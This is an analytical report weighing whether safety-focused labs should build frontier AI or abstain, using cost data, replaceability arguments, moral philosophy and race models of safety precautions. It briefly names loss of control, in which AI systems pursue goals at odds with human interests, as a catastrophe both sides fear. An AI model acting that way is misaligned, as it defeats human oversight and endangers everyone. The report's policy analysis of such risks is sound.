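# Whether safety-focused organizations should build frontier AI or abstain: the beliefs that decide the question

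## The choice between building and abstaining, and how to compare them

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. Only a few companies build them. Some of the people in charge of these companies think the technology could end in catastrophe, but they build it anyway because they expect others to build it regardless, and with less care. Other people with much the same fear think that anyone who holds it should not build frontier AI. Both groups already believe AI is dangerous, so settling that question would do little to resolve their disagreement about what an organization with that belief should do.

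Building means that an organization trains and runs its own frontier models, whether or not it sells them. Abstaining means not training them, either by never starting or by stopping later (exit). An organization that only tests other companies' models or lobbies about them is abstaining in this sense.

### Who can build at the frontier

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting both the original run and later fine-tuning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, an unofficial copy). A "large" frontier developer also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. A fixed threshold suits a law, but it is a poor test of who counts as a builder here, because a company can stay above 10^26 operations for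 years while falling far behind the leaders, and much of the case for building depends on keeping up with them.

Cost limits who can build frontier AI more than any law does. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024) that the cost of a frontier training run had grown two- to threefold a year for eight years, and they projected runs of over a billion dollars by 2027. A chart in Poleg's *The price of the frontier* shows that the most expensive run up to July 2026 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, though these estimates are quite uncertain.

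*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a tenth went to the final runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took 23% and 12%. If most of the spending is on exploration, a company that watches the leaders and learns what works might avoid much of it. Denain and Wu looked for signs of this and found the evidence inconclusive, which is reasonable with data on only three companies. Still, leading and following may cost very different amounts, which matters for the options below.

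Frontier developers have to pay for hardware as well as research. A one-gigawatt data center costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, and OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware, so others pay the upfront cost, but the two companies commit to paying it back. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's filing with the US securities regulator shows more than $895 billion of planned spending, about half of it due before the end of 2030, according to Rubio-Licht's *Anthropic's spending exposes AI's profit problem* (2026). Anthropic's quarterly revenue was $17 billion and its quarterly loss was $23.3 billion.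 A safety-focused organization building at this scale has to keep increasing its sales and cannot operate only as a research laboratory.

*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (Epoch AI, 2026) puts five companies at the front of the field: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 give OpenAI the computing power of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million, though the ranges for the first two are wide and overlap. The companies with the most computing power do not always have the best models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own office. None met the standard for an employee, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch's general index of capabilities. *Evaluating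 Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design and law, and judged Fable 5.2 smart but expensive. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) put OpenAI's annual rate of revenue at over $40 billion in August and Anthropic's, by press reports, at $65 billion. Anthropic, which made the best-known safety argument for building, is therefore now among the leaders. It was a small follower when it first published that argument, and some of the reasoning reads differently now.

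### What both sides fear

The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, wants a worldwide halt to frontier development. In MIRI's *Summary* of its governance research, the institute names four outcomes that any plan has to avoid:

- loss of control, in which AI systems pursue goals at odds with human interests
- misuse, for example to make biological weapons
- war between great powers over AI
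- lock-in, meaning a society stuck for good under harmful rulers or values

The builders list similar dangers. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the original statement of its case, admits that no one knows how to train very powerful systems to reliably behave well. It compares the difficulty to chess, where a grandmaster easily spots a novice's bad moves but a novice has little hope of spotting a grandmaster's. People supervising a system more competent than themselves would be in the novice's position. Anthropic also warned that a competitive race could push companies or nations into deploying systems they had no reason to trust. Critics immediately pointed out that this was an odd warning from a company about to join such a race.

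The two sides disagree about how likely the worst outcome is. MIRI regards human extinction as the probable default. In 2023, Anthropic did not commit to one view and described three possible worlds: an optimistic one in which existing techniques are nearly enough, an intermediate one in which safety is achievable but takes a large scientific effort, and a pessimistic one in which nobody can control a system smarter than people. "Catastrophe" can also refer to events of very different sizes. The threshold in SB 53 is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. Most of the argument about building concerns something far larger, and any comparison of two strategies has to use the same threshold for both.

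### The options

There is more than one way to build and more than one way to abstain. The most ambitious way to build is to lead, which means having the best models and, through them, the most influence over everyone else. A careful leader can pull rivals toward safer practices more strongly, in what Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "race to the top". But being ahead also speeds up the field, a drawback Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

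An organization could instead stay close enough behind the leading developers to keep its research relevant without setting the pace. In 2023 a commenter on a forum copy of Anthropic's essay gave a second-hand report of roughly this plan, which they had heard from an employee. The plan already puzzled the commenter, because Claude had apparently come out ahead of anything then available to the public. The essay does describe some restraint, saying that Anthropic trained the first Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and released it only once the gap to public models had narrowed. Whatever its plan was in 2023, Anthropic does not stay behind the leading developers now.

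A third option is to build now and stop later if the evidence turns bad. Anthropic described something like this in its 2023 essay, writing that in a pessimistic world its role would be to prove that safety techniques fail and to "sound the alarm". Amodei repeated in 2026 that the company would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible. This plan requires someone to recognize when to stop, and Anthropic conceded in the 2023 essay that the worst worlds may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist. It also requires a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in commitments to be able to act on that judgment, and stopping becomes more expensive each year the company continues.

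This is the case for leaving now, while the organization can still bear the losses. It would give up its models, most of its income and its place among the leading developers. In return, it would be free to speak, and people might believe its warning because of what it gave up.

An organization can also never build frontier AI, and work instead through research, evaluation of other companies' models, government or campaigning. Anthropic objected in 2023 that safety researchers have to develop AI systems in-house, because interpretability work (the study of what goes on inside a model), fine-tuning and reinforcement learning all need more than the ability to send a model questions. That argument is weaker in 2026, because Anthropic now works with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with roughly the access of an employee, and Amodei wants the law to require them at every frontier company.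 Part of the objection still holds, because the evaluators' job is to check a company's safety practices, which doesn't give them computing power for their own experiments.

### Two theories of change

A theory of change sets out the steps by which an organization's actions are supposed to lead to the result it wants. Builders and abstainers each have one, and the two can fail at different steps.

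Anthropic's argument for building starts from the claim that safety research is an experimental science, so researchers need to work with the systems they study. Anthropic argues that the most serious problems may arise only in systems close to human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how methods hold up as models grow. It adds that if large models turn out to be dangerous, only work on large models will produce evidence strong enough to convince anyone. Its plan is therefore to stay at or near the frontier, find out how hard AI is to make safe, develop techniques that make models safer, and use them in real products. By 2026 Amodei put more weight on influencing the rest of the industry. He argued that published techniques, good practices that attract talent, and advocacy for regulation would lower the risk from every developer's models,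 making the total risk lower than it would have been without Anthropic.

Anthropic's reasoning relies on the observation that abilities appear in larger models suddenly and without warning. In 2023, a commenter on Anthropic's essay accepted this premise but argued that it is equally a reason to stop making models larger and to work on explaining the surprises already seen, such as what changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4. On this view, a company that cannot understand and control its present models should not be expected to manage with the next ones. A builder can answer that rivals will not wait while it studies its current models. That answer is a claim about replaceability, the degree to which others would do what a lab does if that lab did not, rather than about experiments. The scientific argument for building therefore depends on this claim as well.

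On the other side, MIRI and the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, both want AI development halted, and neither trains frontier models. MIRI compared four possible courses: a halt by international agreement, a US national project to reach superintelligence first, light-touch regulation much like today's, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It judged only the halt acceptable. The first step would be an "off switch", the legal and technical means to monitor advanced chips and shut projects down, which governments could build before they agreed on whether to use it. Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argued in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that getting the risk very low will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so in Lifland's view some agreement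 between the two is probably unavoidable, and the best first step is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible.

These arguments are about whether governments should impose a halt, which would bind everyone. A lab that abstains binds only itself, so its choice is a separate question. Someone can consistently want a halt and keep building until it comes, or think a halt is hopeless and still refuse to take part. The view that the world should stop implies that a particular lab should stop only if one also believes something further, such as that its leaving would make a halt more likely or that its staying makes one less likely, and people on both sides often skip this step.

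### What makes a belief a crux

A belief is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their decision. Most disagreements, including many loud ones, are not cruxes.

Amodei and Lifland disagree on some questions that affect the choice between building and abstaining, and on others that don't. Amodei proposes that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait. Settling this disagreement wouldn't change either side's choice. If Lifland accepted 60 days, the AI Futures Project would still want a pause, and if Amodei accepted a year, Anthropic would still be building. The time needed to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe does affect the choice. Lifland doesn't think a year or two will be enough. Someone who became convinced that it would be, and that a domestic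 slowdown could provide that time, would lose the main reason for putting an international halt first. For Amodei, the related crux is whether safe AI is possible at all, because Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it isn't. A promise like that is worth more if the person making it can say beforehand what evidence would trigger it.

The choice depends more on how much the organization's presence changes the danger than on how large the danger is. In the 2023 discussion of Anthropic's essay, an employee described colleagues' views as spread more or less evenly over the three kinds of world, and said that a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic one would be "absolutely terrifying". A critic thought the same figure far too high for a company that was speeding up AI development. Both could accept one in three and still disagree about whether to build, because they could differ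 on how much the company's presence changes that figure.

### A formula for the comparison

That change can be written as a sum. The formula here is this report's own simplification, and nobody on either side has adopted it.

If the organization abstains, a rival's system determines the outcome, with a risk of catastrophe $r_{\text{rival}}$. The organization reduces this risk by $C$ through means other than building, which leaves a risk of $r_{\text{rival}} - C$.

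Now suppose that it builds. With probability $q$ its own system decides the outcome, at risk $r_{\text{own}}$, and otherwise a rival's does. Its presence also removes some risk through norms ($N$) and through better regulation ($P$), and adds some through acceleration ($A$). The total is

$$q\,r_{\text{own}} + (1-q)\,r_{\text{rival}} - N - P + A.$$

Building lowers risk if this total is smaller than the one for abstaining. Subtracting one from the other leaves

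$$q\,(r_{\text{rival}} - r_{\text{own}}) + N + P - A - C > 0.$$

| Term | What it stands for | The belief that sets it |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | The chance that the lab's own system decides the outcome | Whether the lab will be in front when it matters |
| $r_{\text{rival}} - r_{\text{own}}$ | The safety gap: how much riskier a rival's system would be | Whether the lab stays safer than its rivals under competition |
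| $N$ | Risk removed because rivals copy safer practices | How far a leading developer sets norms |
| $P$ | Risk removed through better regulation | Whether good rules need the help of insiders who build |
| $A$ | Risk added because dangerous capabilities arrive sooner | Replaceability |
| $C$ | Risk the organization would have removed from outside | What independence and exit are worth, and what outsiders can do |

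$A$ is close to zero if rivals would reach the same capabilities on the same date without the lab. Otherwise it can be large, depending on what the lab does with its models as well as on whether it trains them. A commenter on Anthropic's essay ranked the possibilities by how much they speed up the field, from least to most: building nothing, building in complete secrecy, building something that competitors hear about, showing it off, and releasing it to customers with the resulting publicity. A company with expenses like Anthropic's needs paying customers, which puts it at the end of that list.

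The time left before the decisive systems arrive is not a separate variable because it scales several of the others. Norms take time to spread, laws take time to pass, and most of what an outsider can do takes time too, so a shorter wait reduces $N$, $P$ and $C$ together. It reduces the first term less, since that term depends on who is ahead at the end. The effect on acceleration is harder to determine, because a lost month matters more when fewer months are left to prepare.

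The terms are not independent either. Leading raises $q$ and probably $N$, but it also raises $A$, which is the tension Amodei describes. Following closely lowers all three. An argument is inconsistent if it assumes a lab has a leader's influence but a follower's effect on acceleration, or the reverse. Regulation is easy to miscount in a similar way, because $P$ should include only what the organization achieves because it builds, and whatever it could have achieved as an outsider belongs in $C$.

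The formula measures only risk, so it leaves out the benefits of AI, in medicine for example, which Amodei counts as part of the case for building. It also assumes that one system decides the outcome. If several powerful systems exist side by side, $q$ becomes vaguer, something like the lab's share of influence over events. The term $r_{\text{own}}$ has to cover all four of MIRI's outcomes, because a lab whose models did exactly as they were told could still help cause a war or put too much power in a few hands.

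The formula also gives different answers before and after a company has started. Leaving can't undo the acceleration a lab has already caused, so $A$ counts only what the lab would add from now on. $C$ changes too, because a company that leaves the frontier can offer things that one that never started can't, such as inside knowledge and the attention its departure would attract. So two people could agree that a company should never have started and still disagree about whether it should stop.

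## Replaceability: whether someone else would build it anyway

Labs deciding whether to start or stop building frontier AI hear the same argument for building it, that someone else will do it anyway. This argument contains at least three claims, though people usually debate it as one, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

### What someone else would have to replace

The claim that someone else would build frontier AI anyway can mean three things. The first is that if a lab never builds a certain kind of system, another developer eventually will. The second is that the other developer will build it at about the same time as the lab would have. The third is that if the lab leaves, other people and money will take over its work, so the total effort at the frontier stays the same.

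Suppose one of five leading companies closes. Its researchers take jobs in universities and government, its investors put their money elsewhere, and the other four companies reach the next major capability five months later than they would have. The closure delays the capability and takes researchers and money out of the field, but it doesn't prevent the capability from being built. If the company had been far behind the leaders, its closure could take hundreds of researchers out of the field without delaying the capability at all.

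The claims affect different parts of the formula for comparing building with abstaining. If nobody else would build the capability, abstaining would remove nearly all of the risk, which would largely settle the question. The date determines the acceleration term, $A$. Resources also affect $A$, because a rival that hires a departed lab's staff will move faster. They affect $C$, the risk an organization can remove from outside, because researchers who don't join a rival can work on something else.

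Computing power is probably the easiest resource to replace, because if a lab left the field, the owners of the chips it rented would look for another customer. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the industry would make up for even a large loss fairly quickly.

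The effect of staff is harder to judge because it depends on where they would otherwise work. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the funder Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025, preferred the industry with Anthropic to the industry without it, but added that a fair comparison has to consider what all of Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing. Anthropic's closure would remove little talent from frontier development if most of them went to OpenAI or Google, but a lot if they went to nonprofits to do safety research.

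AI is also changing how much a lab's people matter. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. It argues that if AI systems eventually ran their own development, computing power and efficiency gains would set the pace. A lab's chips would then matter more than its staff, and the lab would be easier to replace. For now, people are better than AI at choosing which problems to work on and which results to trust, so losing a few hundred experienced researchers would still slow the field somewhat.

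### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument for building looks like this:

1. If this lab doesn't build, another developer will reach the same capability.
2. The other developer will do so at about the same time.
3. So the lab does little to prevent or postpone the danger by staying out.
4. By building, the lab can make the outcome somewhat safer.
5. It couldn't do as much good from outside.
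6. So it should build.

The third premise does not strictly follow from the first two. Even if a rival would arrive on the same date, the lab's presence might make that rival less careful, in which case staying out would reduce the danger. The fourth premise depends partly on whether the replacement would be less careful than the lab, which is a separate crux.

Carlsmith thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building will destroy humanity's future, and doesn't think the medical and economic benefits currently justify any developer in building superintelligence. For Carlsmith, the only viable justification is the possibility that someone else will build it anyway. Without this first premise, Carlsmith would have no argument for building, whereas Amodei, who also wants to build for the sake of AI's benefits, could still have one.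 Carlsmith also warned that the justification has bad versions, such as wanting to be part of the action.

Carlsmith thinks a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence yet, but he doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down alone. One objection is that the AI race resembles a prisoner's dilemma, in which each participant does better by racing but all would do better if nobody raced. Perhaps Anthropic should act as it would want every lab to act. Carlsmith replies that some competitors say they will go ahead whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic can't treat its own choice as a choice for all of them. This is a good reply if those competitors mean it, but companies have reasons to sound unstoppable, and their public statements are weak evidence of what they would do if a rival quit.

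*When AI builds itself* applies the replaceability argument to pausing. Anthropic argues that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who the front-runner is, without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. It expects that it would slow or pause if there were a way to verify that other developers at or near the frontier had done so. The company has an obvious interest in concluding against a unilateral pause. Its argument also leaves open how long another company would need to take the lead, and the value of a unilateral pause depends heavily on whether that is a week or a year.

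### Glover's weapons scientist

Philosophers discussed this excuse long before AI companies existed. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), Jonathan Glover begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if the country did no such research, but says, truthfully, that someone else would do it anyway.

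Glover judged such cases only by their consequences, so in his view taking the job isn't wrong if it really makes no difference. But he thought people reach this conclusion far too easily, according to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the paper. One mistake is a "size illusion", in which someone sees that an act barely affects a huge problem and concludes that it barely affects anyone. A lab that lowers the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point hardly changes the odds, but with eight billion people alive, it saves eight million lives in expectation. The same arithmetic applies to a lab that raises the chance by that much.

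Another mistake is to confuse two kinds of threshold. Once a candidate has a majority in an election, further votes change nothing. But everyone's pollution adds to the harm, even if each contribution is too small to notice. Glover illustrated this with a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. Each bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, but together the bandits leave the whole village hungry. Glover held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the harm, equal to one villager's lunch.

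If four other companies are going to build frontier AI, a fifth doesn't affect whether it arrives, so that question is more like the election. But the fifth can affect when it arrives, which makes the date more like the beans. Five companies that publish results, compete for customers and push one another to release sooner may each bring dangerous systems forward by only a few weeks. Each can truthfully say that the systems were coming anyway, but by Glover's reasoning each is still responsible for making them arrive those few weeks earlier.

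Glover also worried that people who believed the excuse that someone else would do it anyway would use it to rationalize terrible things, often when their acts did make a difference. The founders of every AI company can use the same excuse, and each may be right given what the others are doing. But if they all act on it, there are five frontier developers when there might have been two.

The main reply, from Bernard Williams, rejects consequentialism itself, and Glover discusses it in the paper. In Williams's best-known example, a captain is about to shoot twenty villagers but will spare nineteen if a visitor, Jim, shoots one. That villager would die either way. Williams objected that counting deaths leaves out the important fact that Jim would be the killer. He argued that people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves, and that a moral theory attacks their integrity if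 it treats them only as a means to the best outcome. Another of his examples is closer to AI. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, can take a job developing them, knowing that a more zealous scientist will get it if he refuses. Williams thought George could refuse, though he also thought Jim should probably shoot.

Someone who accepts this reply in the case of AI would refuse to build even if they were certain that a less careful rival would take their place, so replaceability isn't a crux for them. But most people in this debate, including most abstainers, care about the consequences, so it matters to them how replaceable the labs are.

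### How far behind the replacements are

If a leading lab abstained, its nearest replacement would be the lab closest to it in capability. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied just behind them. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.5, for example, scores 158, with a range from 155 to 166.

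The leaders have somewhat different strengths. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives Astra an overall score of 166 and Fable 5.1 164, but Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering by 167 to 164. AI speeds up AI research most directly through software, so losing Anthropic might set the frontier back a little more than the overall scores suggest. Still, if Anthropic had closed in the fall of 2026, customers could have bought a roughly comparable model the same day.

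Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, give an idea of how far behind the next group of developers is. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China's Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best from the United States, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag at release has varied a lot. It was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo.

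Other measurements give similar or longer lags. Epoch AI finds an average of four months since January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. The lag is probably shorter on public benchmarks because developers can tune their models to them, which would make open models look closer to the frontier than they are.

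This is good evidence that others can build the same capability, but weaker evidence about how soon they would do it without Anthropic. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the true lag could be longer. A follower can also see which approaches worked, which may save it much of the cost of exploration, as Denain and Wu suggested without finding firm evidence. In Raschka's comparison, Anthropic's models were the first to reach the levels that Kimi and Ergo later matched. Kimi was three months behind, but it might have taken longer if Anthropic had not been in the industry. If Anthropic closed, however, its rivals could hire its staff and rent its chips, which would shorten the delay.

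### The Claude that Anthropic held back

In the spring of 2022, for example, Anthropic, a safety-focused lab, declined to go first and kept the first Claude for safety research. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30 of that year. Anthropic released Claude the following March, the same month OpenAI released GPT-4.

A builder can take this as proof that restraint is futile. Anthropic gave up a chance to lead, and the race began anyway. OpenAI released a public chatbot within about half a year and got the users, the revenue and the fame.

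An abstainer can cite the same half year as evidence for restraint. ChatGPT's success set off the commercial race, which might have started months earlier if Anthropic had released Claude in the spring of 2022. On this reading, someone else would have built the capability anyway, but one small company's restraint delayed the race by several months. Nobody can check this, because nobody knows how the public would have responded to Claude that spring or whether OpenAI would have hurried to answer it.

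Anthropic held back a product but kept training models and doing research, so it was never abstaining. It also made no public commitment that other labs could have matched. The case therefore shows that a lab can't count on quiet restraint to keep a technology off the market for long, but not what would happen if a leading lab publicly quit.

### A model of the race

Even if a lab's rivals would build frontier AI on the same date without it, its presence may change how careful they are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability $c$, a random number between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest $c - s$ wins, so precautions reduce a team's chance of winning. The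 winner's system works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at $1 - e$, where $e$ is the level of enmity. When $e$ is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when $e$ is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When $\mu$ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given the others' choices (a Nash equilibrium).

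Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning is worth $se$ more to it than letting a rival win. The cost is a higher chance of disaster if it wins, which it does one time in $n$, so the cost is $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en},$$

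as long as $\mu$ is less than $en$. Above that point every team chooses complete safety. Each additional team lowers everyone's precautions, because a team that is unlikely to win has less to lose by gambling.

Armstrong and colleagues derived similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that know everyone's. With $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

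| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 50% | 60% | 61% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race here is more dangerous when teams know their own or each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead. More teams usually make the race more dangerous too. But if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, more teams can make the race safer, because only weak teams take those risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, the risk is 3.0% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

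The defense of building concerns a more careful entrant, which the paper's model doesn't include because all of its teams are alike. But we can easily add one to the case without information. Suppose four ordinary teams have an enmity of 1, and a fifth team joins that always takes full precautions but is skilled enough to win one race in five anyway. Each ordinary team now also wins one race in five, so its safety level falls from $\mu/4$ to $\mu/5$, exactly as if another ordinary team had joined. The fifth of races that the careful team wins end safely, so the total risk is $\frac{4}{5}(1 - \frac{\mu}{5})$.

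| $\mu$ | Four ordinary teams | Five ordinary teams | Four ordinary teams and one careful team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 48% |
| 3 | 25% | 40% | 32% |

A careful entrant is always better than an ordinary one, but whether it is better than no entrant depends on how dangerous the race already is. It helps considerably if the race is very dangerous, but makes things worse if the race is fairly safe, because the harm from putting pressure on the other teams then outweighs the benefit of the races it wins. The example also favors the entrant by assuming it has more skill than its rivals, which it needs to win so often while taking full precautions. With average skill, it would win less often and change the total risk less in either direction. So in this model, a lab has the best reason to join a race that is going badly and should stay out of one that is going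 reasonably well.

The model doesn't include time, so it can't show whether an additional team would make the danger arrive sooner. It also treats safety only as a handicap and assumes that rivals never copy a careful team's methods, whereas much of what Anthropic hopes for is that they will. In the formula for comparing building and abstaining, the effect on rivals' precautions belongs under norms, $N$, and Armstrong and colleagues give a reason to think $N$ could be negative.

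### Later models

Gan (2026) also considers timing in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Labs divide their computing power among customers, safety research and capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Going slower allows more time for safety research. But each lab counts only its own share of the danger its speed creates, while it keeps the full benefit of arriving early and a better chance at a large commercial prize.

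Gan expresses the problem as a hurdle, the reduction in danger that one more month of delay has to bring before a lab will accept the delay. For $N$ racing labs the hurdle is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi,$$

where $r$ is the monthly discount rate, $\kappa$ is how much the prize depends on arriving early, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of what the industry stands to gain. With three labs the hurdle comes to 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that binds everyone it is only $r$, or 0.25%, because no lab can get ahead of the others. The three racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe, whereas under the common rule they take 69 months and the chance is 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions of the model. The useful part is how the results change with the number of labs.

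Two labs take about 28 months, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Four labs take under 15 months, with an 81% chance. Five labs give the same figures as four, because with four, each lab is already putting every chip it can into capability research. Gan therefore agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that more competitors usually mean more danger. But in the main version of the model, one lab leaving a field of five changes nothing. In another version, where each lab adds a fixed amount of danger, the total risk rises with every lab up to five, so each departure lowers it.

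Both versions of the model assume that each lab has its own chips and that rivals don't get them when it leaves. If the owners of the chips rented them to the remaining labs, leaving would do less good than Gan's figures suggest.

Gan also considers a lab that stays in the race but slows down. Its rivals slow down less than it does, and for small changes they may even speed up, depending on how large the prize is compared with what each lab already has. Gan concludes that one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, which is close to Anthropic's position on unilateral pauses. But leaving the race is different from slowing down in the model, and the drop from 75% to 53% when one of three labs leaves is a large effect.

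The later models differ from Armstrong and colleagues' mostly on the effects of information. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can adjust their pace over time, and hidden capabilities make a slow pace harder to sustain. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a threshold for how well two firms can monitor each other. A race in which neither firm ever stops, which makes ruin certain, is possible only at or below that threshold. The results differ because each team in the 2013 model chooses its precautions once, so it can use knowledge of its rivals only to judge how much risk to take. When firms can respond to each other, one can slow down because it sees the other slowing. Since real labs revise their plans constantly, the later assumption is more realistic, and it supports Anthropic's emphasis on verification.

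Gan adds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. Sharing the findings behind a lead can end a race, even though revealing only that the lead exists may intensify it. Gan presents this as an ideal case because real publication comes with delays, labs keep some of their work private, and foreign rivals can read the results too.

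There is little experimental evidence. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that players who fell behind made more unsafe choices, which fits the 2013 result that weaker teams gamble more. If this holds for real companies, a careful lab that takes the lead may make the companies behind it less careful. But the finding is suggestive at most, because it came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylized race in which unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them.

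### Whether exits add up

Abstainers can argue that one lab's departure is valuable partly because of the exits and agreements that follow, even if it accomplishes little by itself. Each exit leaves fewer companies, which can reach an agreement more easily. Glover described similar effects, which he called spirals. A party that loses votes looks less worth voting for and then loses more, so a vote that seems to change nothing may help start or stop a collapse.

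The race models partly support this. Without information, and with $\mu = 2$ and $e = 1$, going from five teams to four lowers the risk from 60% to 50%, a further drop to three teams lowers it to 33%, and a drop to two lowers it to zero. In Gan's main version, the first departure from a field of five does not lower the risk, the second lowers it from 81% to 75%, and the third lowers it to 53%. Later exits lower the risk more than early ones in both models, so a series of exits is valuable, but leaving first makes sense mainly if others are likely to follow.

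The claim about agreement is weaker because it depends on which labs leave. The labs most willing to quit over safety are probably also the most willing to sign a pause. Suppose one of five companies would sign today and four would refuse. If the willing company leaves, a pause still requires persuading the other four. The exit helps only if it changes the minds of the people who remain, for example by alarming their governments or employees or by making the race feel less urgent.

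There is some evidence that the number of companies isn't the main obstacle. Gan describes a White House accord of September 29, 2026, in which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all accepted safety controls and audits without any company having to leave the race first. But the accord has no penalties and no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, and the speed limit is the part that would require them to give something up.

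The number of companies at the frontier can also go back up. Open-weight developers are three to six months behind on Raschka's measure, so an exit leaves room near the frontier for a company that wasn't part of any earlier agreement. Anthropic says a meaningful pause would need well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others had stopped. By that standard, an exit by one American company would leave most of the requirements unmet.

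Even a long series of exits might not be enough. With only two labs left, Gan's hurdle for accepting another month of delay is still 5% a month, twenty times what it would be under a common rule. Each lab would still gain by speeding up, so a voluntary agreement to go slowly would probably not last.

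## The safety gap: whether a safety-focused builder stays safer than its rivals

If a rival would build the same system at the same time, a lab that fears catastrophe has a reason to build only if its own system would be less dangerous than the rival's. This difference in danger is the safety gap, $r_{\text{rival}} - r_{\text{own}}$ in the formula, and it has to exist when dangerous capabilities arrive. If they arrive in 2030, a lab's unusual care in 2023 doesn't help once the lab has become average.

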